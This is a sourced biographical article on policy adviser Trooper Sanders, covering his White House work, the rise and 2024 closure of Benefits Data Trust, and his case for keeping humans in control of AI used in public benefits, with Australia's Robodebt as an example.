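# Trooper Sanders: White House policy work, Benefits Data Trust and advice on AI

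## Education and policy work before 2019

Trooper Sanders is an American policy adviser and nonprofit executive from Detroit. He worked in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, ran Benefits Data Trust, a Philadelphia nonprofit that helped people claim government benefits, and has advised the federal government and the states on artificial intelligence (AI). His main posts were:

- 1995–1996: policy analyst, Prince of Wales's Business Leaders Forum
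- 1996–2001: policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore and Tipper Gore
- 2001–2002: national director, HOPE Coalition
- 2002–2003: fellow of the Robert Bosch Foundation in Germany
- 2003–2005: communications post at the American Constitution Society; founder of Time to Vote (2004)
- 2005–2009: domestic policy adviser to Bill Clinton and his foundation
- 2009–2011: deputy director of policy and projects for First Lady Michelle Obama
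- 2012–2018: founder of Wise Whisper, and for most of that time senior adviser at HelloWallet
- 2017–2019: fellow of the Rockefeller Foundation
- 2019–2024: chief executive, Benefits Data Trust
- 2022: joined the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president
- By 2026: president of the State AI Safety Roundtable

Most of the dates before 2019 come from Sanders's own LinkedIn profile, as copied in about January 2020 to *Trooper Sanders* on LittleSis, an online database of influential people. White House staff lists support the dates for the Obama years, and biographies from several employers agree on the order of the rest.

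Public benefits, the subject of his longest recent job, are government programmes that help people pay for food, health care, housing and other needs. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, is the federal food aid programme, which the states run. Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes, which the states run and fund jointly with the federal government. People generally have to apply, and many who qualify don't. Some don't know they are eligible, or assume that having a job rules them out. Others give up when faced with a long form and a request for payslips, or lose their benefits because a renewal letter went to an old address. A family that qualifies for two programmes may have to prove the same income twice. The nonprofit data.org, in its profile *Trooper Sanders*, puts the value of unclaimed benefits at more than $60 billion.

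Sanders first ran an organisation devoted to that problem in 2019. Much of his earlier work was persuading companies and charities to take on public tasks that the law did not require.

### Education

Sanders has a bachelor's degree in international political economy from the University of Michigan, a master's in regulation from the London School of Economics and a master of laws (LLM) in computer and communications law from the University of London. He probably earned the LLM last, since biographies from his Clinton Foundation and HelloWallet years mention the London School of Economics but no law degree.

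Around January 2020, he was also pursuing a doctorate in intelligence studies, according to LittleSis. The AAA-ICDR Foundation's *Trooper Sanders*, a biography written after his term on the national AI committee, lists only his three earlier degrees, so he may not have finished the doctorate.

### Early posts, 1995 to 2009

Sanders's first job was in London, at an organisation that the then Prince of Wales had founded to promote corporate social responsibility in poorer countries. He set up its programme in Egypt, which brought businesses and community groups together on social projects. He also worked on ties between the World Bank and companies in emerging economies, according to Personal Democracy Forum's *Trooper Sanders*, a speaker biography from his time at HelloWallet.

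In 1996 he moved to the Office of the Vice President, where he stayed until the Clinton administration ended in 2001. *Trooper Sanders, CK’91*, from his old school, Cranbrook Schools, lists his subjects there as mental health, homelessness, school safety and crime. The list doesn't give results or link him to any particular Clinton-era law or programme. He also wrote speeches for Tipper Gore.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Sanders helped create the HOPE Coalition and directed it for about seven months. It recruited people from banks and other financial firms to give free advice to people in financial trouble after a disaster, starting with those who lost their jobs in the recession that followed the attacks. From June 2002 to August 2003 he was in Germany as a transatlantic fellow of the Robert Bosch Foundation, on a leadership programme meant to strengthen German-American ties.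 His placements were with Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, and Ashoka, which supports people starting social ventures.

Back in the United States, he handled communications for the American Constitution Society, a national network of progressive lawyers, from September 2003 to March 2005. He was associate director for communications by his own account, but Cranbrook Schools lists him as director and Personal Democracy Forum as an adviser.

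During the 2004 election season, Sanders founded Time to Vote, a campaign that asked employers to give staff flexible leave on Election Day, with particular attention to workers from communities historically kept from voting. It also told voters about rights they already had. According to a post listed in BenefitsLink's *Employees' Election Day Rights* (November 2004), most states required employers to give workers time off to vote, but such a right does little for workers who don't know about it, and unclaimed benefits present a similar problem. Neither Cranbrook Schools nor Personal Democracy Forum reports how many employers changed their practices.

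From 2005 to 2009 Sanders was domestic policy adviser to Bill Clinton and the William J. Clinton Foundation, where he oversaw the foundation's American programmes on economic opportunity and children's health. The foundation worked against childhood obesity mainly through the Alliance for a Healthier Generation, which it formed with the American Heart Association in May 2005. Mike Huckabee, then the Republican governor of Arkansas, co-chaired the alliance. According to the Clinton Foundation's *Program to Help Schools Create Healthier Environment for Students*, the alliance used a grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation to work with schools on preventing obesity.

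Benefits Data Trust's later biography, *Trooper Sanders*, is very likely referring to this work when it credits him with leading the creation of nonprofit ventures on childhood obesity, among other subjects. That may overstate his role, since the alliance had two large parent organisations and a governor at its head, and Sanders joined the foundation in the year the alliance began.

### The Obama White House, 2009 to 2011

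Sanders joined the White House staff in January 2009, as Barack Obama took office, and left in August 2011. The White House (2009) listed him in its annual staff report to Congress as deputy director of policy and projects for the First Lady, with a salary of $70,000. Two years later he had the same title and earned $85,000, when the median White House salary was $69,115, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House salaries, 2011*. The Obama Foundation's *Taking up the baton* lists Jocelyn Frye as Michelle Obama's policy director throughout his time there, so by title Sanders was a deputy in a small policy team.

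The office he worked in has very little formal power. A First Lady holds no elected post, and neither she nor her staff can sign an executive order, issue a regulation, direct a department or spend the money that Congress votes for a programme. She can, however, advise the president and reach a large audience. *The Office of the First Lady* (Borrelli, Tenpas and Wright, 2024), a briefing for incoming White House staff, describes advising the president and communications as her most important tasks. It puts her staff at 16 to 25 people on average since 1992 and notes that the office's budget is part of the White House budget.

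An aide in that position can seek change through the president, who can order federal departments to act, or through the First Lady, who can ask everyone else to. The White House used both approaches on military families, Sanders's main subject.

On 12 May 2010 Michelle Obama called on every part of American society to support the families of people in uniform, about one per cent of the population. On 25 May she and Jill Biden, the vice president's wife, met Leadership 18, a coalition of nonprofit chief executives. Its 22 member organisations together served more than 87 million people a year. Sanders (2010) described the meeting for the White House website in *The First Lady and Dr. Jill Biden Discuss Military Families*. Those attending included the heads of the American Red Cross, Goodwill, the YMCA and Catholic Charities, and Admiral Mike Mullen, the country's most senior military officer.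 Sanders reported no commitments from the meeting and described the aim as building a lasting coalition.

#### The study directive

That spring the president commissioned Presidential Study Directive 9. A study directive orders departments to review a problem together and report back. This one required Cabinet secretaries and agency heads, including many outside the Department of Defense, to take a coordinated approach to military families.

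The report, signed by every Cabinet secretary, came out on 24 January 2011 with nearly 50 commitments. Government Executive's *Agencies outline efforts to support military families* (2011) lists its four priorities as military children's education, families' psychological health, careers and education for military spouses, and child care. The commitments varied in weight. The Department of Education adopted a policy that let officials favour grant applications serving military students, a real change in who gets money. The Treasury had a new office, under Holly Petraeus, to protect service families from predatory lenders. Other items were a conference in Chicago and a review of military benefits and pay. The most ambitious was a pledge by four departments to end homelessness among veterans by 2015. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated at the time that 107,000 veterans were homeless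 on any given night. Veterans' homelessness fell in the following years but did not end.

Four departments also promised to speed up work on professional licences. A nurse or teacher married to a soldier may need a new licence after each move to another state, which can mean months without work. But states issue these licences, and a presidential directive does not bind them. It also cannot make a company hold a job open for a spouse who has to move.

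#### Joining Forces

Michelle Obama and Jill Biden launched the Joining Forces campaign in April 2011 to reach people the directive could not. It covered employment, education and wellness, including mental health. Sanchez (2011), in *White House urges Americans to support military families*, reported the first pledges. Some companies pledged to guarantee military spouses a job at their next posting, and one set aside a tenth of its positions for veterans. The US Chamber of Commerce agreed to host more than 100 job fairs. The campaign asked states to help spouses get licences and to ease children's moves between schools, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed to coordinate commitments.

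All of this was voluntary. The pledges listed on launch day suggest that the organisers were good at recruiting partners, but they don't show how many spouses found work. Sanders left four months later, so anything the campaign achieved after that depended mostly on other people.

After a gap, the Biden White House relaunched Joining Forces in 2021 and hired Rory Brosius, who had worked on Michelle Obama's staff, to lead its strategy, according to Axios' *Jill Biden leans on Michelle Obama alums* (2022). In *Remarks by First Lady Jill Biden at a Joining Forces Celebration* (2025), Jill Biden said that the initiative's executive director now ranked as a senior member of the White House team.

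The Rockefeller Foundation's page on Sanders's later fellowship credits him with setting up Joining Forces and "shepherding" the directive, and Personal Democracy Forum says he led the First Lady's work on military families. Both statements come from biographies of the kind that people usually supply themselves. Koby Langley (2011), a Defense Department adviser who helped with the directive, wrote at the time in *The President and First Lady on Strengthening Our Military Families* that Colonel Mike Harasimowicz of the National Security Council led its task force. The accounts are compatible, since the National Security Council could have run the formal review while the First Lady's aide kept her office involved and pressed the civilian departments to contribute. That would make Sanders an important participant in the directive but not its leader. The case that he set up Joining Forces is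 stronger, because the campaign belonged to the First Lady and he handled military families for her.

#### International work and Let's Move!

Sanders was also Michelle Obama's principal adviser on international affairs, by his own description. He developed her programme for engaging young people abroad and managed her public diplomacy, including trips to Africa, Europe and Latin America.

The records don't show that Sanders worked on Let's Move!, the First Lady's campaign against childhood obesity, though he worked on the same problem at the Clinton Foundation. His profile and biographies credit him with work on military families and international affairs in these years, and the White House's *Robin Schepper* names Schepper as executive director of Let's Move!.

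### Consulting and the Rockefeller fellowship, 2012 to 2019

In January 2012 Sanders founded Wise Whisper, a consulting practice whose clients included financial technology start-ups, philanthropic projects and business leaders. It helped them design programmes on social problems and find partners for those programmes. Benefits Data Trust says he ran it for eight years, but the dates on his own profile, which end in August 2018, amount to six years and eight months.

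For most of that period, from November 2012 to April 2017, Sanders was also counsellor on public policy and politics to HelloWallet. The company sold large employers software that gave their workers guidance on personal finances, and it later became part of the investment research firm Morningstar. His work with software meant to improve household finances at scale was closer to his later work on benefits than anything he had done in government.

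AI became his main subject in October 2017, when he began a two-year fellowship at the Rockefeller Foundation. According to the foundation, his project, "Silicon Main Street", had two aims. One was to find technology careers outside the technology sector for people from traditionally marginalised groups. Hospitals and freight companies also need people to run their data systems, and some hospitals are in towns without a software industry.

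The other aim was to bring civil rights and equal opportunity organisations closer to the newer networks that were shaping the economic, ethical and social norms of digital technology. Civil rights groups had decades of experience with discrimination in hiring, lending and housing. Companies were starting to use software for parts of those decisions, and the people who wrote the software, or the ethical principles for it, often came from outside the civil rights field.

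The foundation's description is written entirely in the future tense, so it doesn't show how far Sanders got with either aim. It comes with a video of his, *What's at stake for equity in the AI revolution?*, but no report or set of recommendations.

In September 2019, Sanders said in Generocity's *Meet Trooper Sanders, Benefits Data Trust’s new CEO* (2019) that he expected his military family work to help in his next job, because it had been about how a community engages with the families in it. He was also optimistic about technology and data, and saw "enormous potential to serve people better and more efficiently". He took over at Benefits Data Trust on 16 September.

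## Running Benefits Data Trust, 2019 to 2024

Warren Kantor, a former credit card executive, founded Benefits Data Trust (BDT) in 2005. He had found it hard to help his widowed mother sign up for a prescription drug benefit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Benefits Data Trust, recipient of the $20M MacKenzie Scott grant, replaced CEO*. Card companies identify people likely to qualify and write to them before they apply. Kantor wanted to see whether the same marketing could reach people missing out on public benefits.

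### How BDT found and helped people

BDT's work began when a state agency, or sometimes a health insurer, gave it data on people enrolled in one programme. BDT cleaned the data and compared it with another programme's records. Someone on Medicaid but not SNAP has already shown that their income is low, so they probably qualify for SNAP too.

BDT then sent those people a letter or text with a number to call. A call-centre worker asked about the household and used BDT's software to check eligibility for more than a dozen programmes at once. The worker filled in the applications over the phone and submitted them. Benefits Data Trust's *Feedback on the Upcoming White House Conference on Hunger, Nutrition, and Health* (2022) also describes the follow-up, which included help if an application got stuck and a personal letter explaining which documents to send. Government offices still decided who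 got benefits.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly nonprofit links people in need with benefits they don’t even know* (2020) gives the example of Robin Gentry. She was 59, too ill to work, and living in South Philadelphia with two of her adult children on a disability cheque. State data showed that her family had once applied for SNAP and that officials had refused because one son earned $1 too much. He had since lost his job. BDT wrote to Gentry offering help, she accepted, and BDT checked her eligibility for 19 federal and state programmes. She received Medicaid and $140 a month in SNAP.

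State and city agencies and health insurers paid for this work under contract. Philadelphia, for example, contributed $1.3 million to an annual budget of $16.2 million in 2020. The contracts did not cover the full cost. Donors made up the difference, so BDT had to raise more money as it helped more people under these contracts. The Center for High Impact Philanthropy's *Benefits Data Trust* (2022) put the philanthropic share of revenue at about 55%.

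### Evidence that the help worked

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that the economists Finkelstein and Notowidigdo ran with BDT before Sanders arrived. The trial, reported in *Take-up and Targeting* (2019), studied about 30,000 older people who probably qualified for SNAP but were not enrolled. All lived in Pennsylvania households with someone aged 60 or over on Medicaid, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Informational Mailings on SNAP Enrollment in the United States*.

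In late 2015 the researchers split the study's participants at random into three equal groups. They told people in the first group that they were likely to be eligible for SNAP. They told the second group the same thing and offered BDT's help with applying. The third group got neither. Over the next nine months, 6% of the third group enrolled in SNAP, compared with 11% of those who got only the information and 18% of those also offered help.

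Information alone led to about one extra enrolment for every 20 people, and information with help led to about one for every eight. Those are large effects for a letter and a phone call. Still, 82% of the people offered help did not enrol, though some may not have qualified.

In the same trial, people who enrolled because of the outreach received lower benefits, and were less sick, than those who enrolled without it. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo concluded that the obstacles to enrolling may be greater for needier people, and that this reduced the value of the outreach. The benefits were still substantial for a poor household, averaging $1,300 a year according to Benefits Data Trust's *SNAP Take-up and Targeting*.

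A count of everyone BDT helped to enrol will overstate the difference it made, because some of them would have enrolled anyway. If 6 in 100 people would have done so, about a third of the enrolments in the group offered help were not due to BDT. The share will differ for other programmes and age groups.

Other evidence is weaker or more mixed. Benefits Data Trust's *Reaching The Underserved In Pennsylvania* describes an earlier federal pilot in which the research firm Mathematica found that BDT had raised SNAP enrolment among older people with low incomes. At Chesapeake College in rural Maryland, BDT emailed nearly 600 students and texted about 300. About 27 called and seven applications resulted, according to WHYY's *Philly’s Benefits Data Trust shutters after 20 years*. A college official still considered the outreach a success because it was new and made students more aware of the help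 available.

### The benefits access gap

BDT justified its growth with an estimate of the benefits access gap, the total value of unclaimed benefits. In Sanders's first years, BDT put the gap at $60 billion a year. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Modernizing Access to the Safety Net* (2021) calls this BDT's "rough estimate" and notes that nobody publishes regular, authoritative figures.

The obvious way to build such an estimate is to multiply the number of eligible people who are not enrolled in each programme by its average benefit, then add the results. The foundation's report gives both numbers for six programmes, with data from between 2009 and 2017. The last column below shows their product.

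| Programme | Eligible but not enrolled | Average yearly benefit | Unclaimed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 7.3 million | $1,509 | $11.1 billion |
| Medicaid, parents | 1.7 million | $5,149 | $8.7 billion |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | 5.0 million | $1,460 | $7.3 billion |
| Help with Medicare costs | 3.8 million | $1,626 | $6.1 billion |
| Medicaid and related cover, children | 2.0 million | $2,842 | $5.8 billion |
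| WIC (food aid for mothers and young children) | 6.9 million | $495 | $3.4 billion |

These come to about $42 billion. The other $18 billion or so would have to come from programmes not in the table, such as student grants and housing aid, or from different data. The foundation's report doesn't include BDT's exact calculation. The method also assumes that unenrolled people would receive the average benefit, but the Pennsylvania trial suggests many would get less.

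In July 2022 BDT was still using the $60 billion estimate, which it described as pre-pandemic. By February 2023 a fact sheet from Benefits Data Trust (2023) put the figure at "more than $80 billion", without explaining the increase. One likely reason is that the estimate covered more programmes. The web page announcing Benefits Data Trust's *Meeting the Challenge* includes the Affordable Connectivity Program, a new federal subsidy for internet access, among those covered. Bigger benefit payments could also have raised the total. The increase therefore doesn't show that more people were missing out or that BDT's work was failing.

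### Growth and the Scott gift

BDT had about 170 employees when Sanders started in September 2019. Six months later the pandemic closed benefits offices as millions of people lost their jobs. BDT sent its staff home to work, opened hotlines for the public and hired 60 more outreach specialists. By 2022 it had 340 employees.

It also had money to expand. The Rockefeller Foundation, where Sanders had been a fellow, gave $5 million, and Mastercard's charitable arm committed $2.5 million. BDT planned to double the number of states it worked in and secure another $2.5 billion in benefits over five years.

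BDT met the first aim more clearly than the second. It worked in 14 states in 2022, according to its report on that year, *Meeting the Challenge*. But it ran call centres for only seven of them, one more than in 2020. Much of the expansion was advice and data work for state governments. In Louisiana, for instance, BDT helped the health department identify 100,000 households to tell about WIC.

The call centres and digital tools helped people obtain $153 million in benefits in 2020 and $255 million in 2022, when BDT had a record number of applications. The five-year plan implied $500 million a year, though that figure may have included benefits people gained through changes in state policy. BDT said such changes had made access easier for 3.3 million people, a figure that includes everyone who faced a simpler process, whether or not they enrolled. Its report lists this as a result for 2022,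 while the fact sheet gives the same number for the whole period since 2019.

In March 2022 the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott gave BDT $20 million with no conditions. Sanders learned of the gift in a seven-minute phone call. In Generocity's *What a $20 million donation will do for the “benefits access challenge”* (2022), he called it a down payment on a decade of work to make the benefits access problem "go away". BDT later called this work its "10-year moonshot", with the goal that everyone who qualified could apply for benefits in 20 minutes or less.

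That was ambitious, since BDT's own calls often took longer and the states controlled the forms. BDT did help Washington State plan a system that would let people apply for several programmes in under 20 minutes. Sanders was more cautious about what benefits could do, telling Generocity that they would not, by themselves, have a "structural and intergenerational impact on poverty".

Revenue rose from $28 million in 2021 to $46 million in 2022. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Benefits Data Trust* show why it increased. All figures are in millions of dollars.

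| Year | Income from services | Contributions | Total revenue | Spending | Surplus or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.6 | 16.5 | 25.3 | 15.4 | +10.0 |
| 2020 | 9.8 | 16.6 | 26.5 | 21.5 | +5.0 |
| 2021 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 0.0 |
| 2022 | 12.9 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 34.8 | +11.2 |
| 2023 | 12.8 | 15.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 | −8.7 |
| 2024 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 23.9 | −17.9 |

The 2022 surplus depended on Scott's gift. Assuming BDT recorded the whole gift that year, it would have lost almost $9 million without it, about as much as it lost in 2023. Spending had more than doubled since 2019, while income from services had risen by about half. To cover the difference between spending and service income, BDT needed about $7 million from donors in 2019 and about $24 million in 2023.

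Most of the extra spending went to staff. Sanders's own pay, $325,115 in 2023, was less than 1% of the total. BDT already depended on donors before he took over, and it had also lost money in 2015 and 2017, but those losses were much smaller.

### From the 2023 loss to the closure

In October 2023 BDT was on track to lose $9.8 million that year, according to a board document that The Philadelphia Inquirer obtained. The final loss was a little smaller. BDT cut 43 positions late in the year, 32 of them vacant, as Sanders reported in a memo of 8 December.

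That month the board also saw a forecast that BDT would break even in 2024 on revenue of $32 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Benefits Data Trust is leaving employees and supporters in the dark* (2024). To do so, BDT would have to raise over $3 million more than in 2023 and spend about $5 million less. It ended the year with $12 million in unrestricted reserves, so the forecast was not absurd.

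It turned out to be badly wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Benefits Data Trust failed to find a partner* (2024) reported that some grants were delayed and BDT ran short of cash. Contributions for all of 2024 were less than $1 million.

On 11 June 2024 BDT announced that Wendy Starner, its chief financial officer, had replaced Sanders on an interim basis. The tax filing gives his last day as 9 June. The board gave no public reason. WHYY reported that he had resigned, but The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that the board had ousted him. Route Fifty's *A nonprofit’s abrupt closure puts access to public benefits at risk* (2024) reported that he had been relieved of his duties. Sanders declined to comment to Route Fifty and does not appear to have given a public account since.

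Two weeks later the board voted unanimously to close BDT, blaming "a perfect storm of circumstances". The decision seems to have surprised BDT's partners. Days before Sanders left, the insurer Independence Blue Cross had announced a new programme with BDT for customers at risk of diabetes.

Kantor and other leaders then looked for another organisation to take over the work. The call centre took its last call on 25 July, and on 30 July BDT confirmed that the search had failed. BDT closed on 24 August, cutting 273 jobs.

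BDT's 2024 tax filing lists a bankruptcy trustee from 7 October 2024, the day the remaining directors left. At the end of the year, BDT had $13.8 million in assets and $8.1 million in debts. An organisation with more assets than debts can still be unable to pay its bills if donors have restricted the money or haven't yet handed it over, but the filing's summary figures don't show whether this was true of BDT.

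### Competing explanations

In a closing statement from Benefits Data Trust (2024), Kantor blamed the closure on the way BDT was funded. He wrote that contracts had never covered the cost of the service and that the extra donations of the Covid years could not last: "We received some large one-time gifts, and we dared to dream." He denied that malfeasance, misappropriation or fraud had caused the closure.

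Many employees did not accept that events had simply overtaken the organisation, and in early July they published an open letter accusing executives and the board of "gross financial and organizational mismanagement and negligence". The letter had nearly 80 signatures at first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nearly 80 current and former Benefits Data Trust employees demand answers*, and later about 120.

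The letter is evidence of how staff saw the closure, but it offers little proof of negligence. Much of it consists of questions, including when executives noticed the strain, when the board learned of it, and when BDT would release the tax filing expected in March. The signatories also wrote that something had "fundamentally shifted" between May and June, while BDT was still hiring.

Two former managers gave WHYY more specific criticisms. Mike Pearson, who helped run the call centre, said BDT spent heavily on self-service technology, such as eligibility screeners and chatbots, that had limited use. He also said BDT had used some of the Scott gift to raise pay. He thought the rises were a good idea but worried about funding them with a one-off donation. Matt Dragon, a software manager, recalled a push to move every state onto a new computer system by the end of 2024. He thought leaders could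 have looked for a buyer a year earlier.

BDT spent money on technology because it hoped digital tools would let it help more people for less. Call centres are expensive, and wages had risen since the pandemic. BDT estimated that chatbots and text messages led to 12,000 enrolments in 2022, about an eighth of the total. But it spent heavily on the new tools while still paying for the old service.

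The filings support the criticism that BDT committed to costs its regular income could not cover. They don't show who pressed for that spending or who objected. Sanders ran BDT while the costs grew, and the board oversaw its finances. No public evidence establishes why the board removed him, or whether the grant delays alone would have forced a more cautious organisation to close.

### After BDT

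BDT had filed nearly 48,000 applications for 27,018 households in 2023 on behalf of Pennsylvania's Department of Aging alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What the loss of Benefits Data Trust means for two government agencies* (2024). The department's call-centre contractor added staff or other resources to make up for the loss of BDT. Philadelphia's benefits programme continued through other nonprofits, but Tennessee told WHYY that it did not plan to replace BDT.

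Some partners had already stopped relying on BDT. The Campaign for Working Families, which prepares tax returns for people on low incomes, had sent clients to BDT for help with enrolment. Its president told Resolve Philly's *No benefits left behind* that clients waited two or three months, so the charity began enrolling people itself. Pennsylvania had also improved its online screening tool, which made it easier for small nonprofits to do this work.

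They found it harder to replace BDT's matching of large government databases, which had let it reach people like Gentry who had not asked for help. Kristin Romens of the Pew Charitable Trusts, one of BDT's funders, considered the closure a serious loss for the city. But in *Benefits Data Trust's closure should prompt us to rebuild the flawed public*, Romens (2024) also argued that BDT should not have had to exist and that the benefits system needed rebuilding.

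## His case for human control of AI in public benefits

BDT matched government databases using lists that state agencies sent in different formats, and staff had to clean each list before they could contact the people on it. In a keynote speech in November 2022, Sanders said that automating this step had freed four people for other data work. He described the automation as groundwork for AI, according to the speech excerpt in Benefits Data Trust's *Artificial Intelligence for Social Impact*, so the cleaning may not have used AI.

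### Wyatt

BDT's best-known use of AI was Wyatt, a chatbot it launched in 2019 with the College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT. Wyatt helped high school seniors complete the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA), the form required for federal grants and loans. About a third of seniors never complete it.

Hill reports in *Texting chatbot helps high school seniors complete FAFSA* that students who signed up got a text reminder every two weeks and could text back questions, such as whose income to report. Wyatt used natural language processing, a branch of AI that deals with ordinary written language, to recognise the question and choose a reply that BDT had prepared with advice from financial aid experts. Because the replies were prepared in advance, Wyatt was much less likely than a modern chatbot to invent a rule, though it could still misread a question.

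More than 18,000 students used Wyatt in its second year. Maltz reports in *Connecting Students to Financial Aid* that 55% of them had completed the form by the end of February 2021, compared with an estimated 42% of final-year students nationally. That comparison is weak because Wyatt's users all belonged to a College Board scholarship programme and had chosen to use the chatbot. A fairer comparison is within the programme, where 43% of users finished the form in October, against 31% of non-users. But students who sign up for reminders may already be better organised, and BDT said it still needed to separate Wyatt's effect from the characteristics of its users.

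The third-year evaluation partly did that. Sonalkar reported in *Texting Chatbot Helps More High School Students to Apply for College* that users still completed the form at higher rates after BDT's researchers controlled for ethnicity, socioeconomic status and parents' education. The gap was widest in October and then shrank. Wyatt probably got some students to apply earlier, which matters because some states hand out aid until it runs out. The evidence that it produced many extra applications is weaker. *Financial Aid Nudges* (2022) reported a similar result for students renewing their applications, from a randomised trial with about 10,000 undergraduates. Text messages led some to file earlier, but the gains did not last once the messages stopped.

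In January 2024 BDT said that Wyatt had helped 30,000 students get nearly $40 million in federal grants, or about $1,300 each. Like BDT's enrolment figures, that total includes people who would have applied anyway.

### The Learning Hub

In *BDT Launches AI and Human Services Learning Hub*, Sanders announced a "sandbox" where governments, companies, unions, front-line workers and benefit recipients could test uses of AI together. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation helped pay for it. Participants were supposed to agree on principles, test uses of AI that affect people's rights, and write a roadmap for agencies.

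The project seems to have produced very little. Its web page, Benefits Data Trust's *Trustworthy AI and Human Services Learning Hub*, offers a webinar and invites people to help choose what to test, but has no test results, agreed principles or roadmap. BDT also published three video interviews by Sanders, including one with Karen Levy of Cornell University about the monitoring of truck drivers. If the hub ran any tests before BDT closed in August 2024, the results do not appear to be public. This is a loss, because Sanders's argument about human control depends on how people and software work together on actual cases, which the hub could have measured.

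### The 2022 keynote

Sanders spoke in St. Louis in November 2022 at a summit held by Washington University's Social Policy Institute on how charities and public bodies can use data science. His first piece of advice was that organizations should get their data in order before buying sophisticated tools. He also wanted mixed teams, saying that social workers and lawyers should "stress test" a problem in different ways from engineers and data scientists.

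He told the audience that charities, his own sector, are not entitled to anyone's trust, and that their urgency to do good can lead them to take ethical shortcuts. He said they should ask what harm a project could do as well as what good. He also warned about cost, since data specialists are expensive and only a few organisations, mostly private companies, could make the most of large language models, AI systems that learn to produce language from enormous collections of text.

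Sanders asked who is missing when a model learns from books and online chatter, which come from people who publish and post. Some communities have traditions that are more oral than written, and in some, he said, silence carries much of the meaning. He gave the example of African American men who say less to a doctor they don't trust. A model trained only on written records of such visits would miss what the patients held back, and adding more such records would not help.

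### The 2023 article

Sanders set out his position most fully in August 2023, in an article for the website Tech Policy Press. *Humans Must Control Human-Serving AI* addresses the leaders of agencies that provide food, health care and other help. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Low-risk, repetitive tasks take up too much staff time, so agencies can cautiously automate them.
2. AI does not think. Only people do.
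3. Decisions about who is eligible for benefits, or who is right in a dispute, affect people's rights, safety and well-being.
4. In those decisions, AI may therefore support human expertise but must not replace it.
5. Front-line workers and recipients know things that technical staff don't, so both should shape a system from the start, and workers should stay involved for as long as the agency uses it.

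He borrowed his term for human control, "human in the loop", from military debates about weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. He admitted that human control might not keep pace with such weapons, but thought the principle was a necessary first step.

The claim that AI does not think is the most disputable part of the argument, and the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if software made fewer mistakes than staff, a family that lost its food aid would still need someone with the authority to hear an appeal and reverse the decision.

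A more practical difficulty is separating routine tasks from decisions about rights. Typing wages from a payslip into a computer is routine, but a wrong figure changes the benefit, and the state auditors who review samples of SNAP cases record data entry as one cause of payment errors. An agency that automates only "low-risk" tasks can still automate a mistake that makes someone lose their benefits.

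Sanders put much of the responsibility on leaders. If they talk mainly about catching cheats, he argued, their officials will buy "algorithmic night sticks". He wanted agencies to keep ineligible people out and to get help to eligible people efficiently, "with dignity, and free from unwarranted suspicion".

### Robodebt

His main example was Robodebt, a scheme Australia began in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme relied on annual income figures from the tax office. The software divided a person's yearly pay evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported their income. Those who could not received a demand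 for repayment.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims benefits and correctly reports no income for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads their A$26,000 in pay evenly over all 26 fortnights, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight without work. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the false debt would be A$6,500. Averaging also understates their income while they were working, but they claimed no benefits then, so the errors do not cancel out.

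Deanna Amato worked full-time for six months, then stopped to study on a student benefit. Robodebt spread her wages over the whole year, according to her evidence quoted in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Her 2019 court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

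Before Robodebt, compliance officers looked at suspicious cases and contacted the people involved. The new system left recipients to check the calculation themselves, often with payslips from years earlier. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", as quoted in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023). The 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) include genuine consultation with front-line staff on new programmes, a clear way for people to challenge automated decisions, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that outside experts can examine them.

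Sanders stretched the term when he wrote that the Australian government "used AI" to pursue suspected fraud. Dividing by the number of fortnights is arithmetic, and the system did not learn from data. Murray and colleagues describe it as a comparatively simple algorithm whose harms were "entirely predictable". The Royal Commission called it a system of business rules, in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

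His lesson still holds despite the correction. The government hurt people by sending out debt notices in bulk without anyone checking them, and that can happen with a spreadsheet or a language model. If anything, AI makes checking harder, because a system that has learned from data may fail in ways its designers did not expect, while anyone who saw Robodebt's formula could work out what was wrong with it.

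Robodebt is less convincing as evidence that human control is enough. People chose the averaging rule, and one government department had advised that it was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and that another misled the ombudsman who investigated the scheme in 2017. Caseworkers might have stopped many of the false debts individually, but the scheme would still have been unlawful. Sanders partly allowed for this when he called leadership the key lesson from Australia, but his proposals include little about what should happen when leaders are at fault.

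### The limits of human review

The main objection to keeping a human in the loop is that the human may not notice when the software is wrong. Researchers call the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice "automation bias". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Effort is a serious problem in a benefits office, where accepting a warning may take a click but rejecting it may mean reading a case file and phoning the family.

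Reviewers may also get worse over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who got direct answers from AI came to rely on it more and then became less able to detect even obvious errors. He argues that time pressure and productivity targets can turn human review into a formality.

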